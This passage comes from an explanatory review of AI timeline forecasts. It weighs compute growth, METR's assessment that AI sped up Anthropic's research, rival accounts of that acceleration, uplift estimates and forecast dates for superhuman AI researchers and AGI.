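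The proportional rule still matters without the assumption that compute will keep growing at its current rate. Suppose falling chip prices increased Anthropic's compute by only 30% a year, instead of the current rate of about fivefold a year. Under the rule, horizons would double about every 22 months. If that slowdown had already begun, models would reach a working-year horizon in 2038 instead of 2028. If it began in 2030, models would keep the gains made by then, but each further tenfold increase in horizon would take over six years instead of one.

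In the model, progress is limited by experiments rather than by researchers' labour, so it excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps accelerating its own development without more compute. The paper also sketches a version that includes labour, which gives the same answer if labour grows at the same rate as compute. If AI greatly increases the supply of research labour, growth in compute could slow without slowing progress nearly as much.

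### AI that speeds up AI research

Many people with short timelines add this as a sixth belief, and METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence for it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results and data on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had doubled, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

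The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump, at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. Unreleased models greatly strengthen the case for a sustained acceleration. Earlier in 2026, Todd had suggested that Anthropic might be catching up with its rivals, which would fit the 1.4 figure.

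Tadepalli's reply is that METR ruled out training compute but not the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the company responds by buying *K* times as much compute for them. With his exponents,

speed-up = *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

so labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this gives AI 44% and compute 36%, with the remaining 20% unexplained.

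This assumes that extra compute costs the same however much a company buys. Chips are scarce, so Anthropic would probably buy less, which would raise AI's share. Tadepalli calculates that AI would account for the full 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. That seems steep, but he is reasoning about what a sensible company would do and hasn't seen how much experimental compute Anthropic added.

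The disagreement is partly about accounting, since the extra compute was worth buying only because AI had made the researchers more productive, but it still matters for the forecast. If AI labour produced most of the speed-up by itself, AI research could stay fast after growth in compute slows. If every speed-up needs matching compute, the slowdown will hold back AI researchers too. Tadepalli's explanation, unlike METR's, also fits Whitfill's model, in which progress can't speed up for long unless growth in research compute does.

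Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He argues that more labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without compute limiting it, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. This assumes that only labour had accelerated, which Tadepalli disputed 16 days later. Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion "could go either way". Even without one, he expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast.

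It is also hard to tell how much AI helps individual researchers. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold uplift from internal models, close to her own estimate of about ten. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a fourfold uplift would require the AI to be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including meetings and thinking. The author thought this very unlikely for Mythos, but would radically shorten their timelines if convinced of it.

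METR's randomised pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives a smaller but more trustworthy figure. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This figure can't be compared directly with the staff's estimate because the control group also had AI, and it covers only one easily scored task. But the speed-up came from using a newer model, which suggests that recent gains in AI models carry over to at least some research work.

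Rejecting the sixth belief delays the forecast date only modestly. Lifland and colleagues find that if progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating, a superhuman AI researcher still arrives by the end of 2027. If progress also fell back to half that pace, reaching that point would take until early 2029. Because AGI has to do much more than research, a forecast of AGI in 2027 or 2028 may need AI to speed up research further, but a forecast of AGI within ten years does not. The sixth belief matters much more if AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030, when AI systems doing research would have to make up for slower growth in compute.
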